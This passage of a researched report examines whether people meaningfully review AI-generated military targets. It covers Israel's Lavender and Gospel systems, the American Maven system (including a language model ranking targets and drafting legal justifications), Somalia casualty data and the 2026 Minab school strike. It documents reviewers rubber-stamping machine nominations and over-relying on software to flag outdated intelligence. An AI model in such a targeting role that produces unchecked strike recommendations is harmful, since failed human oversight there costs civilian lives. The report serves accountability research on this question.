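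Mimran and Dahan offer the fullest defence. They call the reported 20-second check alarming, if the report is accurate, but describe it as a very preliminary step. They say the intelligence officer's decision then goes to a target room, where legal and operational advisers, engineers and more senior intelligence officers examine the proposed target and approve or sometimes reject it. In their account, the lawyers check the facts about the target as well as the legality of striking it.

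Mimran, who has represented Israel before UN human rights bodies, has some first-hand knowledge of such reviews. He told AFCEA that he had taken part in deliberations on targets that a system had located, but he did not give dates or name the system. He also wrote the article in *JUSTICE* that presents the number of people involved as reassuring, so both published accounts of legal review come from the same person. He and Dahan rely on the military's formal position to answer the concern that the speed of nomination makes review meaningless. They also recommend separate approval and examination in the target room "without exceptions", which suggests they are not sure that this already happens every time.

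Other reserve officers similarly say that an analyst has to defend a target before someone more senior, who suggests innocent explanations, while specialists in the law of armed conflict ask how he would justify the strike in The Hague. Such questioning could expose a wrong nomination. One of these officers conceded that an analyst may reply that he doesn't know everything but the target makes enough sense to him, or may be too tired to argue and let the target through without objecting.

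Elliott finds it implausible that the lawyers could have reviewed targets diligently at the pace of the strikes. The air force announced that it had struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. Mimran considered 50 a close estimate of the maximum number of lawyers assigned to Southern Command, the headquarters responsible for the war in Gaza, and Elliott assumes that perhaps ten of them were reviewing targets at any one time. Those figures give each lawyer about 17 minutes per target, which is short for a contested case but long enough to read a well-prepared folder and ask questions. The average would be lower if the lawyers also spent time on nominations they rejected, and higher if they had cleared many of the targets before the war.

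Cox, an academic and former military lawyer who replied beneath Elliott's article, rejects the assumption that every target needs legal review. He calls reviewing each file a best practice when staffing allows, and says that a well-trained commander will bring doubtful targets to his lawyer. His point about the law is fair, but it makes the target room less of a safeguard, because legal review then depends on someone noticing that a target is doubtful.

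### How often anyone rejects a target

Several people have commented on how often rejections occur, but only some of them were speaking about machine nominations. Oren Solomon, a reserve brigadier general whom Israel National News describes as a commander in the Gaza Division during combat, blames the army's lawyers for restricting operations. According to The Yeshiva World's *This Is How The Military Advocate General Places IDF Soldiers In Danger*, he said many plans never reach the lawyers because commanders already know the lawyers would refuse them. Cox was speaking of his own service, which included the later years of the American war in Afghanistan.

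| Speaker | Role and vantage point | What he said about rejection |
|---|---|---|
| B., in +972 Magazine | Senior officer who used Lavender | He checked only the sex of junior targets and had "zero added value" |
| C., in +972 Magazine | Officer who used several automated programs | When an attack fell through, staff moved to the next target |
| Mimran, with Dahan, in Mimran and Dahan | Former legal adviser who has taken part in target deliberations | The target room rejects proposals "at times" |
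| Solomon, in The Yeshiva World | Reserve brigadier general and critic of the army's lawyers | Commanders drop many plans before any lawyer sees them |
| Cox, under Elliott's article | Former military lawyer with experience of Afghanistan | In thousands of reviews he very often raised concerns, and on several occasions this averted civilian deaths |

None of these accounts gives both the number of nominations and the number of rejections, so "at times" could mean one proposal in five or one in a thousand. According to Elliott, Mimran also said that lawyers and commanders return the proposals they reject. It is unclear how many of these are resubmitted with better evidence and approved.

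Solomon complained that the lawyers had too much power. He was not discussing AI, but his complaint suggests that a count of rejections might mislead in either direction. If commanders expect a refusal and withhold a plan, the lawyers have stopped it without rejecting anything. They would not have this influence over software unless somebody built their objections into it. Solomon wants fewer legal restrictions and so has a reason to exaggerate, but his complaint is hard to reconcile with the claim that the lawyers approve everything.

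Cox's figures come closest to showing how often objections prevented a mistake. If "several" meant ten and "thousands" meant 2,000, his did so in one review out of 200, although he raised concerns far more often. Even a rate that low could justify the reviews, given the harm each mistake would have done.

Reporters have also described two corrections in Israel, without saying how typical they were. In one, officers noticed that software had mistaken a list of high-school students sitting an exam for a list of possible militants, which could have wrongly marked about 1,000 teenagers. In the other, someone discovered by chance that a machine translation had made an intercepted call sound incriminating. Both corrections depended on a person looking at the original material, which the reported protocol for junior targets did not require.

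### Whether the accounts conflict

Elliott argues that the military describes how the process should work, while the anonymous officers describe how it worked in the first weeks of the war. This explains much of the difference between their accounts, but some of it arises because the speakers had different targets and weeks in mind.

The first days of bombing are poor evidence about Lavender. According to The Washington Post, the air force began with a database that analysts had compiled over years, and turned to Gospel when those targets ran low. Most of the 3,600 targets struck in the first 100 hours were therefore probably old entries, whose main weakness would be their age. Elliott suspects that targets approved before the war went straight into Fire Factory. Lieber Institute's *Beyond the Headlines* (2024) says this program uses data on previously authorised targets to calculate ammunition,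 propose timings and allocate targets. Elliott thinks it risky to combine target-finding with strike planning. Cox replies that the two staffs have always worked closely together and that separating them would endanger civilians. Neither Elliott nor Cox shows whether anybody rechecked the old entries.

The dates in the accounts of Lavender conflict. +972 Magazine puts the sweeping approval about two weeks into the war. E., one of its sources, said that the mass bombing of junior militants took place only in the first week or two, which would mean that it ended at about the time the approval began. A third source said that a few weeks later still, as ground troops entered Gaza, the army extended tracking to everyone Lavender had marked. Units may have stopped checking before anyone formally allowed it, or the officers may remember the timing differently. The Post's account, in which the military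 halved the evidence requirement at the outset and some units later ignored it, would fit the first explanation. By April 2024 the sources agreed that the army no longer generated junior targets for strikes on homes in large numbers.

The target's rank explains another part of the disagreement. The officer who did not want to spend time on junior militants said that verifying the information was worthwhile for a senior commander. A lawyer who worked mainly on strikes against senior commanders could honestly report careful discussion and occasional rejections even if B. was also being honest when he said he added nothing, and neither would be in a position to contradict the other.

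Mimran and Dahan's own explanation, that the officers saw only an early stage, is less convincing. B. served in a target operation room, as did A., another of the six. This may not be the room Mimran describes, but their work there makes it less likely that they knew only the intelligence-gathering phase. B. also said that once he had confirmed that a target was male, the army had permission to bomb him, subject to the examination of civilian harm. Lawyers could have taken part in that examination without anyone checking again whether the man was a fighter. Mimran and Dahan say that this was checked in the target room, so the accounts conflict on this point, at least for junior targets in the weeks when the army relied on Lavender most.

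The military has the records that could resolve the conflicting accounts. The Lieber Institute's *AI-Based Targeting in Gaza* (2024) notes that the military had not disclosed how long legal review took, so experts had interpreted the 20-second claim differently. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* holds that outsiders cannot fully judge the reported claims without access to the systems. In December 2023 the Association for Civil Rights in Israel wrote to the chief military prosecutor and filed a freedom of information request about the use of Gospel. A log of the target room's decisions on junior militants from October to December 2023, including the reason for each refusal, would show whether reviewers ever removed a man from the list because he was not a fighter.

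## Accounts from users of the American Maven system

American forces find and select targets with the Maven Smart System, a platform from the data company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to run image recognition over drone video. Google worked on the project at first but left after more than 3,000 employees signed a letter of protest. Much of what is publicly known about Maven's users comes from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who spent several years on a book about Maven. In an interview for Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, she said the system had more than 25,000 accounts across every American combatant command.

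### What appears on the screen

Manson described the display as "Google Earth for war". Users see a map with white dots, each carrying information such as coordinates, elevation, what is there and whether it is friendly or hostile. The system takes in more than 179 data feeds, according to Manson in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026). Military Times reports that Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals, recommends weapons and assembles strike packages. By the start of the war on Iran in 2026, it also used Claude, a language model from Anthropic, to rank targets by strategic importance and draft a legal justification for each strike.

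Users can check some of these products more easily than others. They can compare a boxed lorry with the drone image, but to check a dot marked "hostile" they have to find out which feeds it came from. A ranking is harder still to check, because it may rest on a wrong fact about the target or a poor judgement of how much that fact matters. Military Times doesn't report whether users can open the intelligence behind a ranking or a drafted justification.

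An analyst who edits the software's fluent draft may also miss a problem she would have noticed if she had written the justification herself. Having to explain why the farm building is a lawful target, for example, may make her realise that her only source is years old.

Palantir has demonstrated one tool that can identify reasons not to strike. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes Target Workbench, in which optional AI scans the available data for signs of civilians, and the user confirms or rejects each detection. A related check searches a circle around the proposed target for schools, hospitals and housing. This search always uses the no-strike list, but the customer chooses the other data, the radius and the number of checks. Palantir's engineers acknowledged that the list can be out of date, and suggested adding phone locations,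 recent photographs and reports from aid workers.

Phone locations might reveal a family sleeping in a farm building, but if the customer had chosen to search only the no-strike list, the check would miss them and the building would look clear. Users can also reject a detection of civilians, which removes a reason to hold fire. A count of all rejections in the system would therefore mix refusals to strike with refusals to believe that civilians were present.

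### The artillery targeter

Manson's best-known account of a user concerns an army artillery targeter who was initially sceptical of the software but came round to it. According to GZERO Media, he found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets came up on his screen, with little insight into why the machine had flagged them. Manson said the process now moves so fast that the ability to verify or cross-check is eroding.

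The summary of her account leaves out whether he was in combat or on an exercise, how many items he accepted, whether he ever rejected one, and how many were right. His change of mind may have been reasonable if he had checked the early nominations and found them sound. But once he stopped checking, he would have been unlikely to notice if the software got worse, for instance in unfamiliar terrain. The missing explanation is more worrying than the clicking, because a targeter who can't see why the machine flagged something has little basis for disputing it, however much time he has.

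His click did not authorise a strike, so other people could still have stopped a bad nomination, though they might reasonably have assumed that he had checked it. One man's habit is weak evidence of how the holders of 25,000 accounts behave. Experiments with cadets give more direct evidence of how common the habit is.

The pace that Manson describes would make the habit hard to avoid. She said the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 a day afterwards, or one every 17 seconds around the clock. If a hundred reviewers split the 5,000 evenly, each would have about 12 minutes per target in a ten-hour shift. It is unclear how many people look at this output or whether anyone examines all of it.

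Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said in a clip that Democracy Now! broadcast that 50 to 100 people spent six months planning about 1,000 targets in the second Gulf War, and that in the Iran war one person did the equivalent work for twice as many in two weeks. Taken literally, the labor per target fell from between 6 and 13 working days to about five minutes, assuming that the one person worked 12 hours a day. Sankar sells the product and may have been speaking loosely, but he offered the figure as praise. The five minutes have to cover all the planning, including any time the person spent doubting the target.

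### How accurate the detections were

Accepting every item does more damage if the software is often wrong. In 2024 Bloomberg published Pentagon data, which Military Times repeats, showing that Maven correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility Maven's figure fell below 30 percent.

If 60 percent means that 60 of every 100 detections were correct, a targeter who accepted them all would pass 40 wrong ones. An analyst who judged the same images herself at the usual human rate would make 16 mistakes, and probably more if she had only a few seconds per image. The published percentages also don't separate objects the software mislabelled from objects it missed, and a reviewer can reject only what appears on the screen.

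These figures are old, so judging Maven fairly in 2026 would require results for its current models. Manson told Democracy Now! that the algorithms had improved, notably after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and American forces used them to look for Russian equipment. In one case, American forces passed on the location of what they identified as a mobile missile launcher, and Ukrainian forces hit it 18 minutes later.

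The early models had been much cruder. Microsoft, one of the contractors, at one point settled for two labels, "people" and "vehicles", because finer distinctions were too hard and could depend on three pixels. Experienced drone screeners could tell a weapon on someone's shoulder from a basket of groceries. A reviewer with that skill could correct the software if she had the footage and was checking more than whether the marked object was a person.

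The confidence value beside a detection might not have warned her. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force said that an experimental targeting program, separate from Maven, had been correct about 25 percent of the time in real conditions while reporting 90 percent confidence. He blamed the training data. Raising the confidence threshold would have removed few of that program's errors if it gave them the same confidence values as its correct answers.

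### What retired officers say about human checks

Retired commanders tend to value the software because it processes intelligence that analysts had no time to read. General Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his staff often left a lot of information unused because they had too few analysts. He favours using AI to help select targets. His argument is a good one for using AI to find evidence, including evidence that would clear somebody. It also implies that a command already short of analysts would need more of them to check the software's output.

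Lieutenant General David Deptula, the principal attack planner for the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, told Task & Purpose that what matters is whether commanders and operators "retain appropriate human judgment over the use of force". He also believes that human approval can be too restrictive. In Air & Space Forces Magazine, he recalled that the head of Central Command had to approve every bomb early in the Afghan war, and that restrictive rules once led American forces to pass up a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar. He asked how many people had died because Omar survived. In 2015, planners told him that approving a target in Syria could take more than 45 days.

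Deptula's question is fair, since a refusal can also harm people. His examples show that American targeting has at times made refusal easy. But those refusals resulted from senior commanders' decisions and restrictive rules, and no algorithm had recommended the targets, so they don't show that an analyst could have blocked a target by objecting to an algorithm's recommendation.

Brigadier General Houston Cantwell described choosing not to strike as an F-16 pilot in 2010. He was flying over an Afghan town where gunmen were firing on an American convoy. The rules allowed him to bomb the buildings they were firing from, but he and his wingman decided not to, because they feared killing civilians nearby and could see that the gunfire was doing little harm. A gunship dealt with the positions 15 minutes later. Cantwell had the evidence in front of him, the authority to hold his fire, and time to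 decide.

Jack Shanahan, the founding director of Project Maven, has been more guarded about how well people and software work together. He told Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that finding the right balance between them would be a crucial part of future training. Albergotti's military sources said that people normally recheck planned targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice an anomaly, they can ask for software to compare satellite images pixel by pixel. This helps a reviewer who already doubts a target, but one who sees only the current image may not know that a wall is new. None of this prevented the strike on the school in Minab. Common Dreams' *Rights Groups Call for UN Member States to Back Treaty* reports that Pentagon investigators appear to have found that excessive reliance on Maven contributed to that strike.

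Lieutenant General Karen Gibson, a former director of intelligence at Central Command, said that a commander will ultimately be held responsible for a strike, "not a machine or a software engineer". But a commander can be held responsible for a mistaken strike without having had any way to discover the error beforehand. The military also has less capacity to find errors afterwards. Military Times, citing Politico, reports that in early 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut Central Command's civilian casualty assessment team from ten people to one.

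None of these officers said how often Maven's users reject what it shows them. They described human judgement as a principle or recalled particular decisions.

On 16 September 2026, researchers and human rights organisations gave evidence in Washington at *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a congressional body. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that they told members human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions that involve AI. Anna Mysyshyn, director of the Institute for Innovative Governance, argued that the presence of an approval button does not prove that a person is in control. Her argument doesn't depend on inside knowledge of Maven, and it applies to the artillery targeter, who had a button but no reason to press a different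 one.

### The vehicle at Barisha

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the casualty monitor Airwars and The Intercept, reconstructs an American strike in Syria in October 2019 from Manson's book and interviews by the American broadcaster NPR. Special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, and most American surveillance was directed at the compound. Nearby, in the village of Barisha, Maven correctly detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The strike killed two friends who were driving a farm labourer named Barakat home from an olive press, and Barakat lost his right arm. The military rejected his claim of harm, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review.

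Maven's detection of the vehicle had some value, because an unnoticed vehicle near a raid could be carrying fighters, but it did not show who was inside. Without the detection, there might have been no strike. Anyone who wanted to stop the attack would have needed evidence about the passengers, or a commander willing to wait because there was none. Soldiers might have died if the commander waited during the raid. It is unclear whether anyone argued for waiting.

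### Somalia before and after Maven

Manson reports that Maven reached Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017. Shabibi compared Airwars' records for the two years on either side of that date, and Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) gives the results. The deaths per strike in the table are calculated from its figures.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
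|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

If deaths per strike had stayed at the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. Roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths correspond to the larger number of strikes, and 19 to a higher toll per strike. The increase in strikes is consistent with Maven's purpose of finding more targets faster, but its backers had hoped the toll per strike would fall.

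Other things changed besides Maven. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities". According to The Intercept (2019), this lifted Obama-era rules that had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike without any software.

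The dates make it harder to separate the causes. About nine months of the "before" period fell after the March designation, so it mixes strict rules with looser ones. Monthly figures might show whether the rise began in March or December, but they would not identify the strikes that involved Maven, because the military keeps the number of such strikes classified. Shabibi accepts that this makes it nearly impossible to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions.

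The counts are also uncertain. Airwars' archived page *US Forces in Somalia* estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths from declared or likely American actions over the whole campaign since 2007. Shabibi's two minimums add up to 104 for four years alone, presumably because he included strikes with weaker attribution. Another organisation, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, collected much of the information from before 2019, so the collector changed during the "after" period.

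Manson's book still gives some grounds for suspecting the software. According to Bot Mutiny, the first models were right less than 30 percent of the time in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10 percent. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, since the models had trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from there. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, called Somalia "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known wars, and Manson writes that mistakes there carried less operational risk. In response to the investigation, Palantir said Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians, but Shabibi found no evidence that it had reduced harm.

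Even complete casualty figures would not show whether reviewers could refuse a target. Airwars counts strikes, so a nomination that a reviewer rejects for good never enters its count. When a strike kills civilians, the number of dead is the same whether the analyst approved it without looking or objected and was overruled. Suppose reviewers receive 100 nominations, 10 of them wrong, and catch 5 of the wrong ones. If new software then sends them 300, 30 of them wrong, and they catch 20, wrongful strikes double from 5 to 10 even though the reviewers now stop two-thirds of the errors instead of half.

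## The inquiry into the 2026 Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, an American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. The American inquiry into the strike reportedly found that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, a reason for doubt that casualty counts would not have recorded. The Pentagon has not published the inquiry, so most of what is known about it comes from unnamed sources who spoke to The New York Times, Bloomberg and CNN, and from other outlets that relayed their reports.

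Counts of the dead range from just over 150 to 182. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that the prosecutor in Minab gave a final toll of 156 in April. The dead were 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a technician from a nearby clinic and a teacher's unborn child. *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* (Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore) repeats Iranian state media's count of 168 children and 14 teachers. The Pentagon's investigators reportedly counted 123 children. The lower figures seem more reliable, because the prosecutor itemised his total and the Pentagon's count of children is close to his.

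### From the wall to the strike

The school building once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and satellite images from 2013 show both in one compound. The New York Times (2026) found from later images that a fence separated the two by 2016. The watchtowers near the building disappeared, three public entrances opened, and a sports field and blue and pink walls appeared. Other analyses date the separation slightly differently, probably because they used different images.

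In 2019 an intelligence analyst studying possible targets in Iran noticed the changes and entered a remark in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to the official target database, and the remark never reached commanders, according to *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike*, a Bloomberg story in the Los Angeles Times. The New York Times had reported earlier that the analyst told one other person.

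The remark's exact wording is unknown. Bloomberg's sources said it concerned changes at the site. In a letter of 13 July summarising press reports, the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) wrote that the remark was that a naval facility appeared to have become a school. A remark about a new fence, for example, would have been easier to ignore than one about a school, but either would have been a reason to re-examine the site.

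Other staff reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but nobody updated the target database. It is unclear what they were checking for or whether they could see the analyst's remark. The New York Times reported that targeting officials were using images that had not been updated for seven years, which would date them to about 2019, when the fence and the sports field were already there. If that date is right, even the old images showed evidence of a school, and the officials needed someone to re-examine them with that possibility in mind.

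When the war began, the Defense Intelligence Agency's data labelled the school building a military target, and officers at Central Command used this data to create the strike coordinates. Newser's *Outdated data may be behind US strike on school* cites people familiar with the operation who said the building was listed as a factory, possibly because it was confused with a nearby arms depot.

Accounts differ on whether the target was the school building or the whole Revolutionary Guard compound. *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reports that sources told The Washington Post the building was on an American target list. Albergotti describes the compound as the likely target. If it was, a reviewer could have correctly confirmed that the Guard still used the compound and missed the school at its edge. If the building had its own entry on the list, a reviewer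 would probably have noticed the problem in a recent photograph.

The first strikes came at about 10:45 on a Saturday morning, the start of the Iranian working week. At least six precise strikes hit the naval compound and a seventh appears to have hit the school directly, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. Later reports say two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and its grounds.

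### Why the remark did not change the record

The Defense Intelligence Agency is responsible for the official database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), and gives each potential target an entry. Planners use these entries to assemble a strike list. The database dates from the 1980s, and people often enter information by hand. Its editing permissions made it hard for outside analysts to correct a record.

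In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, described MIDB as "unable to meet current needs". The Pentagon plans to replace it with the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System, or MARS, which automates more of the work. The transition is years late, and staff now use both systems. A targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026, and that Bloomberg reviewed, still treats MIDB as the authoritative source.

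Analysts record remarks about satellite images in systems other than the official database, and at least two of these systems have historically had no connection to it. An analyst can therefore see a playground in an image and write a note about it without affecting the target's entry. A planner who opens the entry years later sees the old label and no sign that anyone has questioned it.

None of the published accounts says whether the analyst in 2019 also submitted a change request. A link between the systems might have saved the school if the analyst assumed that a remark in the tool was enough, but more automation might not have helped if the analyst filed a request and the responsible office ignored it.

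Letting any remark delete a target automatically would be risky, because analysts make mistakes and a wrong remark could remove a real missile store from the database. But a remark could mark an entry as disputed and require someone to resolve the dispute before a strike. Under that rule, neither the analyst nor the person the analyst told would have needed the authority to remove the target.

MIDB also serves as the national database for no-strike lists. If nobody had entered the school in it, a planner who compared the strike list with the no-strike list would have found no conflict. A street map or an Iranian business directory would have been a better check because neither depended on MIDB. Albergotti notes that Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

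Old records are a familiar problem. In the mid-2010s some American targeting data on Syria was 10 or 20 years old, and intelligence staff worked double shifts and weekends to update it. From 2017 they spent more than a year updating several thousand targets in North Korea. Once analysts have listed a building as a possible target, it may go unreviewed until someone considers striking it, a former senior defence official said, according to Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*. This leaves much of the checking until just before a war, when analysts have the least time for it.

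### The warnings that commanders reportedly bypassed

Straight Arrow News summarises a July 2026 CNN report that commanders had received a more general warning. Three people familiar with the decisions told CNN that the Pentagon's targeting systems flagged some Iranian records as outdated and in need of review, and that senior commanders approved some strikes anyway. Two of them said the commanders did this for "expediency" and that it contributed directly to the strike on the school.

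CNN's sources said that both MIDB and MARS made clear that staff had to update information on Iranian targets before using it, according to an article from China's state news agency, *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026). The sources also said that Pentagon leaders kept pressing junior officers to supply targets quickly. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) adds that analysts updated mobile and higher-threat targets first and left fixed sites largely unverified.

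*Ударът по училище в Иран със стотици убити деца*, a Bulgarian summary of CNN's report, says that a senior officer had to approve adding such a target to the strike list. But the officer could approve it without having anyone update the record.

The warnings also contained much less information than the analyst's remark, which was about one building and gave a reason to doubt that it was still military. A warning meant only that a record was old, and most old records of military bases are probably still right. Suppose 500 records carry a warning and 10 of those records are wrong. A commander who rejects every flagged target prevents 10 wrongful strikes but gives up 490 real targets. A commander in a hurry might accept a one-in-50 chance that the record is wrong, especially if he has seen many such warnings before.

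Commanders could have postponed strikes on fixed sites until someone had examined a recent image, instead of either approving every flagged target or rejecting them all. In the invented case, at 20 minutes a record, that would take about 167 hours, or one ten-hour day for 17 analysts. It would take much longer if they had to wait for new images, as the work on North Korea shows. Waiting could also weaken the military effect of a strike, since people and equipment may leave a base once a war starts. But for Minab, evidence already existed in satellite images from December 2025, which appeared to show people playing in the schoolyard.

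CNN's sources said the strike that hit the school was among those that commanders approved despite the warnings. The sources did not name the commanders, and it is unclear from the published summaries whether anyone saw a warning beside the Minab entry or just approved a long list that contained it.

Vetting, which is optional, would have given other agencies a chance to examine new images and discuss disagreements about the site. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that it would be "unthinkable" for a commander to skip it for planned attacks on a campaign's opening day. Central Command reviewed targets before the war, but whether it started the formal vetting process is unclear, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Jack Shanahan, Project Maven's founding director, said there was no excuse for a command failing to verify its intelligence.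 He also called targeting a moribund career field and said he could barely find people to do the work in 2017.

Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all the feasible precautions the law requires. A UN-backed fact-finding mission later concluded that the school was clearly identifiable as civilian and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The White House rejected the mission's findings.

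### What Maven did

In March, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign told Albergotti that the humans who gather intelligence and analyse satellite photographs were to blame. In his account, the military used AI mostly to identify unknown or moving targets, whereas planners would have selected the Minab base in advance. Officials who spoke to The New York Times that month also thought new technology was unlikely to be the cause, although investigators had examined the possibility. Both reports appeared before the investigator submitted his findings in April.

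A later account gives software a larger role. Some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to identify old or conflicting intelligence, according to Zee News, which cites officials familiar with the investigation. Other outlets have repeated similar claims, but these appear to come from one Bloomberg investigation, so the repetition adds no independent confirmation. A later Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, credits that investigation with the finding that "over-reliance" on AI contributed to the attack. Bloomberg probably published the investigation by mid-September, because Press TV's *Pentagon probe finds 'cascade of preventable failures' behind US strike* (2026) repeated another of its findings on 19 September.

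Both accounts could be true. Analysts and officers may have failed to correct the record, and some may have checked less carefully because they trusted the software to find problems. Zee News also says there is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or independently decided to attack the school.

Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior officials have said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets in the Iran campaign. Maven may therefore have displayed or ranked the Minab record, but nobody has established this publicly. The incorrect military label came from the Defense Intelligence Agency's data, so the Minab strike is weak evidence about how reviewers treat machine nominations, but better evidence about whether a correct doubt can reach the people who approve a strike.

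Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that nothing indicated its software was at fault. This is a fair answer to the charge that Maven malfunctioned, but it also means that some users expected the software to perform a check that Palantir did not consider part of the software's job. If an officer skipped that check because he thought Maven had done it, nobody would have done it. Palantir later developed tools to recheck the underlying intelligence and flag information that could disqualify a target.

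Maven could have found this contradiction only if it had received both the database entry and the analyst's remark, and if someone had set it up to compare them. It is not publicly known whether the analyst's tool supplied data to Maven. The users' expectation that Maven would reveal the contradiction was still understandable, because the software combines so many sources.

CNN's account is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's. If the targeting systems flagged old records, staff did not need Maven to discover that the intelligence was old. Perhaps the warnings appeared in the databases but not on Maven's display, or the commanders who saw them were not the staff who relied on Maven. If people never saw the warnings, they need a better display, but if commanders saw them and went ahead, the remedy is a rule that stops a strike until someone has updated the record.

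Albergotti thinks AI probably wouldn't have made this error, because it can process far more information and even an internet search could have revealed the school. Some targeting experts similarly propose automated checks against public sources such as Google Maps that would flag anomalies for human review. Such a check could have found the information missing from the database. It would also have given commanders another warning, but CNN's sources say they were already approving strikes despite warnings.

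### An unpublished investigation

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, ordered the investigation and appointed an Air Force general from outside the command to lead it. The general submitted his findings in April. On 19 May Cooper told lawmakers that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026).

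Cohen reported in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that by early July the Pentagon had not ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a noteworthy strike. In such a review, analysts examine all the relevant images and other intelligence. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace the review, and that the delay since April was due to the need to examine failures going back years.

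Cohen's sources were more critical. They said Central Command had "locked down" the interviews with those involved and let only a handful of officers see them, although the material could have helped commanders who were still choosing targets in Iran. One source said the Pentagon was in "damage control". The sources recalled that in 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency had similarly reviewed American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites and contradicted President Trump's claims of success. The agency's director later lost his job.

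In October, advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told some Pentagon staff that they planned to withhold the Minab report until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would require its release to lawmakers. In November, after the elections, Central Command had still not published it, according to an Atlantic article translated in Lebanon24's *تقرير أميركي*. On 22 November, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), also drawing on The Atlantic, reported that the causes of the strike were still unexplained.

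The Pentagon does not appear to have announced any disciplinary action over the strike, though it could have taken some privately. On 8 October more than 70 Democratic lawmakers wrote to Hegseth about an "apparent lack of action and accountability".

Until the Pentagon publishes the report, some parts of the story are better supported than others. Anyone can check the changes to the school in commercial satellite images. The New York Times and Bloomberg both reported the analyst's doubt, and the senators repeat it in their letters without adding evidence. The claims about what commanders ignored and what staff expected of Maven rest on fewer reports. The unnamed sources may also want to protect their own organisations, since intelligence officials have reason to blame commanders, and commanders have reason to blame the database or the software.

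If the reports about the 2019 remark are right, an analyst correctly doubted the target almost seven years before the strike but did not prevent it. The analyst had the evidence and the skill to interpret it, but could not get anyone with authority over the record to respond. One inquiry cannot show how often this happens, because when a remark does reach the database and someone removes the target, no strike follows and nobody opens an inquiry.

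## Cases in which junior analysts or lawyers objected

The analyst who noticed the changes at Minab left a remark that never reached commanders. In other cases, an analyst's or lawyer's objection did reach someone with more authority. None of these cases began with software nominating a target, so they show how armed forces treat a person who objects, but not whether that person would find it easier or harder to contradict software.

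### The children in the convoy

On 21 February 2010 American helicopters attacked three vehicles in Uruzgan province in southern Afghanistan. American special forces working with Afghan troops in a village in the area believed the vehicles were bringing Taliban fighters to attack them. All the passengers were civilians. The strike killed up to 23 people and injured 12, according to U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010). Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)*, part of geographer Derek Gregory's reconstruction, lists students returning to university, shopkeepers going to buy stock and people with medical appointments.

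*Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (Cloud, Moore and Welsh, 2011) reproduces the official record of what the Americans said as they tracked the convoy for more than four hours. A crew in Nevada flew the drone, and video screeners in Florida identified what its camera showed. The screeners typed their findings into a chat window, a member of the drone crew read them aloud, and the pilot radioed them to an air controller with the ground troops. The ground commander, who would decide on the strike, therefore heard a screener's doubts only if the pilot passed them on, and only in the pilot's words.

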